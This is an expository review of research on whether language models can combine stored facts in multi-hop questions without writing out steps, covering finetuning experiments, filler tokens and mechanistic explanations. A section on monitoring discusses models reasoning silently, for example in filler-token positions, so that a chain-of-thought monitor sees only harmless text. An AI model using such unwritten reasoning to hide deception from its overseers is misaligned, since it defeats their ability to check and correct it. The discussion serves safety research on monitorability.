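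The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. Since it could hardly answer a question without knowing the second fact, which was a real one, the most it could realistically get right was around 65%, and it reached about three tenths of that. Results varied a lot between categories.

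This is better evidence of composition than success on questions about real people, because no training text connects Nadia with Odersky. It also complicates the conclusion of Karmim and colleagues that a person must appear in two-hop text during the original training, since Nadia never did. Scala, however, appears in many documents and in many roles, so success may depend on how well the model knows the bridge entity. The biographies can't settle this, because friends always came from the same group, so people who never appeared in two-hop statements had friends who never did either.

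Llama 3 8B is also at least ten times larger than any of the models trained on biographies, and it learned from ordinary text. It is still unclear why Llama could combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts.

### Facts that share a document

In another experiment with the invented couples, Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a triplet in the same training document, with the marriage first. Llama 3 8B could then answer some of the held-out two-hop questions directly. Adding sentences about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss on the correct answers was still slightly better than random.

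The model may not have combined the facts when it answered, though. If "Showing" regularly comes soon after "Russ" in the training text, training also links Russ directly to Showing, and the two-hop question then takes only one lookup. The same can happen with real facts, because related facts often appear in the same article.

Putting facts side by side isn't always enough. In Karmim and colleagues' experiments, the sentences that name the friend also bring the two facts together, but with those sentences alone, accuracy stayed at 2%. Their models were much smaller and had no earlier training, which may explain the difference.

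Developers usually *pack* several documents into one training sequence to avoid wasting computation, so they can influence which documents a model sees together. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B further on Wikipedia articles from two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. In some runs each sequence contained one article, and in others it contained several related ones. The models then answered questions without access to the articles.

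Packing helped all three models. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 62.3% with one article per sequence to 79.2% with six. On HotpotQA it rose from 56.7% to 67.5%. Packing eight or ten articles was usually worse than packing four or six.

In tests with Gemma 2 2B and pairs of articles, Prato and colleagues found that most of the gain disappeared when they prevented attention between the two articles in a sequence. The gain also depended on forming new pairs for each pass through the data. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 63.7% with new pairs every time, compared with 58.6% for single articles and 57.0% for pairs that never changed.

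These results are weaker evidence of unwritten reasoning than the paper's title suggests. Before answering, the models wrote out the articles they recalled, which is a form of chain of thought. Packing also improved this recall. With single articles, Llama 3.2 3B got the content wrong for 21.8% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA articles whose titles it recalled correctly, but with pairs, only 5.2%. The better answers may therefore come mainly from more accurate recall. The benchmarks also supplied lists of related articles to pack together, and ordinary training text has no such lists.

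### Injecting a document or putting it in the prompt

Some systems try to give a model new documents by changing its weights instead of lengthening its prompt. Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For each passage, they trained a small adapter on the passage, a rewritten version of it, and three questions and answers about it. To answer a question, they added the adapters for the relevant passages to the model's weights.

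Their cleanest test used 300 news articles from 2025, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. Half of the 600 questions required a single fact, and half required several facts from the same article. The researchers always supplied the right passages, so search errors could not affect the results. Qwen2.5-7B scored as follows.

| What the model receives | Single-fact questions | Multi-hop questions |
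|---|---|---|
| The question only | 13.7% | 18.0% |
| Passages in the weights | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Passages in the prompt | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| Passages in both | 80.0% | 74.3% |

Two smaller models showed the same pattern. Supplying facts in the prompt worked far better than supplying them through the weights, but this comparison can't show that facts in the weights are harder to combine, because the adapters mostly failed to make even single facts available. The training was also very light, with one pass through a handful of examples per passage, whereas Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings of each question and got good recall.

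Using both sources together worked best on the news questions. Part of this advantage may come from practice at answering questions in the expected style. To check, Tang and colleagues trained one general adapter on a mixture of passages and questions, then tested it on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA with the right passages in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2WikiMultihopQA, the general adapter raised accuracy from 28.3% to 47.3%, compared with 40.0% for passage-specific adapters. The passage-specific adapters did better in the other five comparisons. None of these tests strictly measured answering without intermediate steps, because a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere.

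### The prompt is no guarantee

Balesni and colleagues also put their invented facts in the prompt, without finetuning. Llama 3 8B read the facts about eleven couples in random order and then had to directly answer a two-hop question about one of them. It did better than chance, although it had failed completely when it learned the same kind of facts separately through finetuning.

Other models of about this size can barely do it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of text. Some were Transformers, and the rest replaced ordinary attention with designs that need less computation. The two-hop test consists of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three each state that another person was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for the birth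 year of someone in this second group. Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3% accuracy.

Almost all models stayed within five percentage points of this figure. Only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%. If a model guesses on the questions it can't solve, a score of 50% means it solves about a quarter of all the questions. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences.

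The models could find a single fact but had difficulty following the link from one person to another. Given five people's birth years and a question about one of them, every model scored at least 99% without extra text, and the Transformers still did with 500 extra tokens. Changing the wording of the two-hop questions, or asking about cities and universities instead of birth years, didn't help.

Allen-Zhu tested *base models*, which had been trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions or reason. He recommends adding simple examples of reasoning over a prompt early in training, since such skills can be hard to teach later. The Llama model that Balesni and colleagues tested had been trained to follow instructions and had a longer original training run, either of which might explain why it did better.

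A much stronger model can easily follow short chains of facts in the prompt. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of years and the physicists who won the Nobel Prize each year. The model had to answer immediately. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of four-hop questions. The task requires only exact matching between tables, so it is easier than finding facts scattered through ordinary prose.

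### What frontier models can do from memory

Greenblatt also tested whether models could answer such questions from their weights. A typical two-hop question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The facts are real, but few texts are likely to connect them, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Greenblatt also designed the questions so that a model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

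These are the scores without a chain of thought, using the prompt format that worked best for each model.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. Opus 4 outperformed the newer Opus 4.5, so progress wasn't uniform. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason first, so its failures without reasoning don't come from missing knowledge.

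The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with *filler tokens*. After each question, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 before the model answered. The numbers contain no information about the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% for two hops and 18% for three, and Opus 4's two-hop score fell to 17%. The Gemini results are a little less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at slightly under 10%.

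Models look up several facts more easily when no lookup depends on another. Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Both models could do the recall and the addition, so the drop comes mainly from having to use the sum to look up another fact.

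Like the models in Greenblatt's tests, those in *ImplicitHop* rarely managed four or more hops. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four to five hops without written reasoning, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are rough estimates from a table of example questions, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's percentages, but they show a clear advance over the models of early 2026.

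### Consequences for monitoring

Taken alone, Balesni and colleagues' experiment with separately learned facts suggests a firm limit on how well models can reason without writing out the steps. If models couldn't combine even two facts that way, they would presumably also have to write out the far more complicated reasoning needed to deceive their evaluators or exploit a flaw in their training, and a monitor could read it.

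The newer results rule out such a firm limit. Current models can follow several steps without writing them down, and each generation may be able to follow more. Failure on trivia also doesn't reliably show what a model can do in a dangerous situation, because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, the relevant facts might then be in the prompt or especially prominent in the model's memory. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly.

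Greenblatt considers the scores with filler tokens the most relevant to such risks, because a model doing real tasks usually has plenty of other text in its input or output that could serve the same purpose. A monitor would see only harmless text while the model used those token positions for reasoning it didn't write down.

A chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor when the task is too long or complicated for the model to complete without it. We can't tell from multi-hop questions how long or complicated a realistic task must be for this to happen. Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend having AI agents attempt realistic tasks while a second model reads their reasoning, and measuring whether the second model catches misbehaviour.

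## Why two-step lookup from weights is hard, and what writing out the steps changes

To say where Russ's spouse was born without writing anything first, a model has to find the spouse, Hay, and then Hay's birthplace, Showing, in one pass through its layers. Researchers have proposed several reasons this fails. The model may store the second fact in layers that come too early to use once it has found Hay. The vector it produces for Hay as an answer may not work for starting another lookup. Chained lookups may also need more storage than the model has.

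### Facts in the wrong layers

A layer can only use what earlier layers have computed. If a model identifies Hay in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace only in layer 10, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. To see at which layer each name appeared, they took a vector from inside the model and inserted it into a second prompt, which led the model to describe what the vector encoded. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) typically appeared around layer 8, at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine"), and the final answer around layer 17, at the end of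 the prompt.

The timing alone is weak evidence that models fail because they find the bridge entity too late. When a model knew both facts but got the two-hop question wrong, the bridge entity still appeared in 41–78% of cases, about as often as when the model answered correctly. In four of the six models, it appeared at most three layers later than in the correct cases, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

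A second experiment is more convincing. Biran and colleagues copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue from there, so that it could use its early layers a second time. This corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. They counted a success if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so no single pair would correct so many answers. Still, the result shows that the early layers often contain what the model needs.

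### Two copies of every fact

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found a similar order in a small model that had learned to combine facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. For 95% of the facts, the training data also included many of the two-hop facts that follow from them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

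The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the first group of facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered nearly all of them. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called *grokking*. Accuracy on two-hop questions about the second group was still zero after 2 million steps.

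By the end, the first five layers looked up the bridge entity and the last three looked up the answer. This requires a second copy of any fact used for a second hop, so the 40,000 facts take at most 80,000 entries. Memorising the training data instead takes 40,000 entries for the single facts and 273,600 for the two-hop facts. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the jump come sooner. A higher ratio of two-hop to single facts also made it come sooner, but adding more data at the same ratio made no difference.

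The second group of facts never appeared as second hops in training, so training did not push the model to copy them into its upper layers. The same explanation fits the results of Karmim and colleagues, who used invented biographies and found that two-hop statements about some people never helped with questions about others. It also fits the results of Balesni and colleagues, who used invented couples. The birthplaces needed for their test questions never appeared as second hops either, and their training data had only about 0.3 two-hop facts for each single fact, compared with about 7 in the main experiment of Wang and colleagues.

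### Evidence against layer order

Balesni and colleagues found that their models performed at chance on two-hop questions. They point out that if layer order were the only obstacle, accuracy should instead be around 50%, because with facts spread evenly over the layers, the second fact would come after the first about half the time.

They also tried to put the facts in the right order across the layers. They trained layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages, then layers 12–24 on the birthplaces, then all layers on two-hop questions, and repeated the whole sequence once. The loss on the held-out questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance, so the right order wasn't sufficient, though it may still be necessary. This training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, but not enough to explain a complete failure.

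Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that names don't always appear in the order that strict hop-by-hop processing predicts. They studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, using the same method as Biran and colleagues to read the vectors. The bridge entity came first on two-hop questions, as expected, but on four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that early MLPs recall many related items at once and that attention in later layers picks out the answer.

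A model may not use an answer that appears early. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still came well before the final answer on four-hop questions (layer 5.4 versus 9.5). When Liu and colleagues disturbed the early vectors at the end of the prompt, it hurt GPT-J considerably but had much less effect on Llama 3, where the reversed order was clearest. The questions were about real facts, so the models may have guessed the answers from the wording without any chain of lookups. The results are good evidence that models don't always work hop by hop, but models may still do so on two-hop questions.

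### An answer is not a key

Balesni and colleagues suspect a different problem: learning two facts separately doesn't teach a model to use the output of one lookup as the input of the next, which a two-hop question requires. The model learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to Hay as an input when it learns where Hay was born.

The linear associative memory makes this precise. Store the two facts in one matrix, with orthogonal embeddings of length one:

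$$W = u_{\text{Hay}}\, e_{\text{Russ}}^{\top} + u_{\text{Showing}}\, e_{\text{Hay}}^{\top} .$$

Looking up Russ gives $u_{\text{Hay}}$. Applying the matrix again gives

$$W\,W e_{\text{Russ}} = (e_{\text{Russ}}^{\top} u_{\text{Hay}})\, u_{\text{Hay}} + (e_{\text{Hay}}^{\top} u_{\text{Hay}})\, u_{\text{Showing}} .$$

If Hay has the same vector as an input and as an output, the first term is zero and the result is exactly $u_{\text{Showing}}$. If the two vectors are independent and random, their dot product is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$. In a matrix that stores many facts, every other stored answer also gets a weight of about this size, so Showing is no more likely than any other city. This matches Balesni and colleagues' finding that the loss on the right answers was no lower than on shuffled ones.

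A second matrix could translate outputs back into inputs:

$$T = \sum_b e_b\, u_b^{\top}, \qquad W\,T\,W e_{\text{Russ}} = u_{\text{Showing}} .$$

A model can learn single facts without learning $T$. If the vectors are arbitrary, $T$ also needs a separate entry for each bridge entity, so training on some couples wouldn't help with others.

Storing facts in learned embeddings doesn't remove the problem. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, the embedding of "Russ" contains the short code for Hay, but not Hay's own embedding, which stores Hay's birthplace.

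Balesni and colleagues tried to train the model to represent the bridge entity internally, by rewarding it when its vector at layer 10 resembled the entity's embedding or predicted the entity. This worked on the training questions but hardly carried over to new ones. On the new questions the model didn't produce the bridge entity, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the mismatch.

### Making the two roles agree

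*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tests the idea more directly, by taking the vector a small model had formed for the bridge entity and using it in place of that entity in a single-hop question. On two-hop combinations outside the training distribution, the model never gave the second answer. Adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, like the self-links that Ma and colleagues used for reversals, let the model answer such two-hop questions.

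A self-link can help here for the same reason as in the table for Mia and Leo. With links from Russ to Hay, from Hay to Hay and from Hay to Showing, the nuclear norm is smallest if the table also links Russ to Showing. Russ and Hay then have the same entries, so what the model has learned about Hay also applies to Russ. Without the self-link, the nuclear norm is smallest if the table leaves out the link from Russ to Showing.

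*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified transformer. With self-links, the learned vectors for the first entity and the bridge entity align, and the model answers two-hop questions perfectly. Without them, the vectors stay nearly orthogonal and the model fails. The successful model doesn't need a second lookup, because it treats Russ as if he were Hay. That would be risky in a real model, since Russ wasn't necessarily born in Showing as Hay was.

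*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment of Wang and colleagues with more kinds of test question. The model eventually succeeded even if the first fact had never been part of a two-hop example, as long as the second fact had. It always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

They attribute this to how the upper layers handle a single fact. The model has usually found the answer by layer 5, and the remaining layers only convert it into the right form for output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced what these layers do almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. If the model sees a fact only on its own, the upper layers therefore never learn to look up the answer from the bridge entity.

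Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on these facts, using the model's internal vectors as inputs instead of tokens. Two-hop accuracy improved substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues had also put the second facts into later layers, but they trained on ordinary text. Those layers learned to respond to the vector at the token "Hay", which may differ from the vector the model computes for Russ's spouse. The two experiments used very different models, but they suggest that two-hop recall depends on the form of the key as well as the layer that stores the fact.

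Another remedy was to run the same four layers twice instead of using eight different ones. The second pass then contains the same facts as the first, and it must take the first pass's output as input. Some test questions relied on a second fact that had appeared in training only on its own, never in a two-hop example. Accuracy on these questions rose from near chance to 97% if the first fact had appeared in two-hop examples, and to 84% if it had not. The gains were smaller in a Llama-style model and on sentences about real facts, where accuracy on these questions was 54–83%.

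The vectors changed as the matrix model predicts. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector as an answer and its vector as an input was about zero in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the model with repeated layers. But repeating layers also solves the problem of layer order, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### The storage cost of several hops

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove how much space is enough to answer $k$-hop questions about their $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. They give two $k$-layer designs for answering without written steps.

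In the first design, every layer contains the full lookup table. Each layer's MLP has one hidden unit for each subject-relation pair, so its width is about $NR$. At each layer, attention fetches the next relation and the MLP replaces the current subject with the answer.

In the second design, each subject's embedding contains the answers to all $R^k$ possible $k$-hop questions about it. Each layer reads one relation and discards the answers that don't match it, until only one is left.

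In an example with $R = 10$ relations, $k = 3$ hops and $N = 4{,}096$ subjects, identifying a subject takes 12 bits. There are 1,000 three-hop questions about each subject, and their answers take 12,000 numbers. The constructions have the following sizes, with the design for written steps included for comparison.

| Design | Layers | Embedding dimension | Hidden units for lookup or selection |
|---|---|---|---|
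| Lookup table in every layer | 3 | 24 | 40,960 per layer |
| All answers in the embedding | 3 | 12,008 | 12,000 in the first layer |
| Written steps | 1 | 144 | 120 |

A fourth hop would raise the embedding dimension in the second design to about 120,000. With written steps it would add only two dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the storage that a model needs without written steps, but it is much weaker than these designs might suggest. One part of the bound shrinks with each extra hop because it is based on the number of separate groups of subjects, which is $N/(2R^{2k})$ rounded down. With $R = 10$ relations and $k = 3$ hops, this number is zero unless there are at least 2 million subjects ($N$). The other part disappears once an embedding has more than about 95 bits. The theorem therefore does not rule out designs that need less storage for 4,096 subjects.

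One such design would keep only the single-hop answers in the embeddings and give the later layers a copy of the embedding table. An MLP with one hidden unit per subject could detect Hay's code and return Hay's full embedding, which is what the matrix $T$ does. This takes about 4,096 units per layer instead of 40,960. Each extra hop then requires another copy of the table, much like the second copy of the facts that Wang and colleagues found.

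Limited storage can't explain every failure. Balesni and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model facts about only 693 couples, and it had room to store those facts several times over. Storage limits are more likely to matter when a model has to combine many facts, over many relations and several hops.

### Writing the bridge entity down

All of these problems disappear if the model writes "Hay" before it answers. The next pass starts from the embedding of "Hay" at the bottom of the network, so the model can again use every layer that stores something about Hay. Choosing a token and looking up its embedding also turns $u_{\text{Hay}}$ into $e_{\text{Hay}}$, exactly as $T$ would. The model already has the table it needs, and it needs no copies in later layers.

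Ravfogel and colleagues' construction needs only one layer for any number of hops. Each subject's embedding contains its ten single-hop answers. After the model writes "Hay", attention brings in the next relation, "birthplace", and the MLP selects the matching answer from Hay's embedding. The model writes that answer as its next token, and the same layer can then handle another hop.

The experiments used one-layer transformers, 2,048 subjects and embeddings of 256 numbers. Models with learned embeddings were almost perfectly accurate when they wrote out the steps, even at four hops and 16 relations. Without written steps, their accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations increased. Models with frozen embeddings failed in nearly all settings, whether or not they wrote out the steps.

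The experimental setup favours written steps in three ways. The models that answered directly had only one layer, while the theory gives them one layer per hop, so lack of depth may explain their failure as well as lack of space. The models with written steps learned from the correct answer to every hop. The main test also gave them the correct earlier steps, although accuracy hardly changed in the cases where a model had to use its own steps.

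The failure with frozen embeddings is harder to interpret. In the single-hop experiments, a model with frozen embeddings of the same size had twice as many facts to learn and recalled 55% of them, so limited storage alone probably doesn't explain why these models did so badly.

### Where the explanations disagree

Every explanation predicts that writing out the steps helps, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that it does. Other experiments can at least distinguish the layer-order explanation from the mismatched-roles one.

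| Change to the model | Prediction if only layer order matters | Prediction if only the mismatch matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train later layers on the second fact, using text | Helps | Doesn't help | Didn't help |
| Copy a late vector into an early layer | Helps | Doesn't help | Often helped, with the best pair of layers |
| Add self-links | Doesn't help | Helps | Helped in small models |
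| Use the same layers for both hops | Helps | Helps | Helped |

Neither explanation fits all four results, but both could be true. A second lookup works only if the fact is stored in a late enough layer, under a key that matches the vector the model has at that point. A model can fail because the fact isn't stored late enough or because the key doesn't match.

Which problem dominates may depend on how well the model knows the bridge entity. Copying vectors back worked in large pretrained models with real people and works, so their early layers must have been able to use at least some of the late vectors. Ordinary text uses a name like John Lennon in many roles, which could bring its input and output vectors closer together and also lead the model to store facts about him in several layers. This conjecture would explain why Llama 3 could work out who created Nadia's favourite programming language,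 where the bridge entity was the familiar Scala, but not where Russ's spouse was born. Comparing the input and output vectors of familiar and newly learned entities in the same model would be a good test.

### Reasoning before a single lookup

Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning also helps with single-hop questions, which none of these explanations covers. They traced this to two causes in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

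The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with the repeated sentence. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the results worse.

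A fixed sentence gives the model more positions to compute at, but it doesn't return any result to the bottom of the network, so it can't solve the problem of layer order the way writing down the bridge entity "Hay" does. The extra positions may let the model try several lookups in parallel, which could also be why lists of numbers helped in Greenblatt's two-hop tests.

The second cause is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name when it answered directly. When it could reason, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model still named the right king. Across many questions, with up to 100 attempts allowed at each,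 a short list of facts provided most of the benefit of reasoning.

Calderon and colleagues also attribute the benefit mainly to better recall. In their tests, reasoning recovered at most 20% of the facts that models had not stored, a much smaller share than it recovered of stored facts. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest.

False facts recalled during reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Part of this gap exists because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. Choosing only attempts whose stated facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

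Models don't automatically reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to factual questions improved their recall further.
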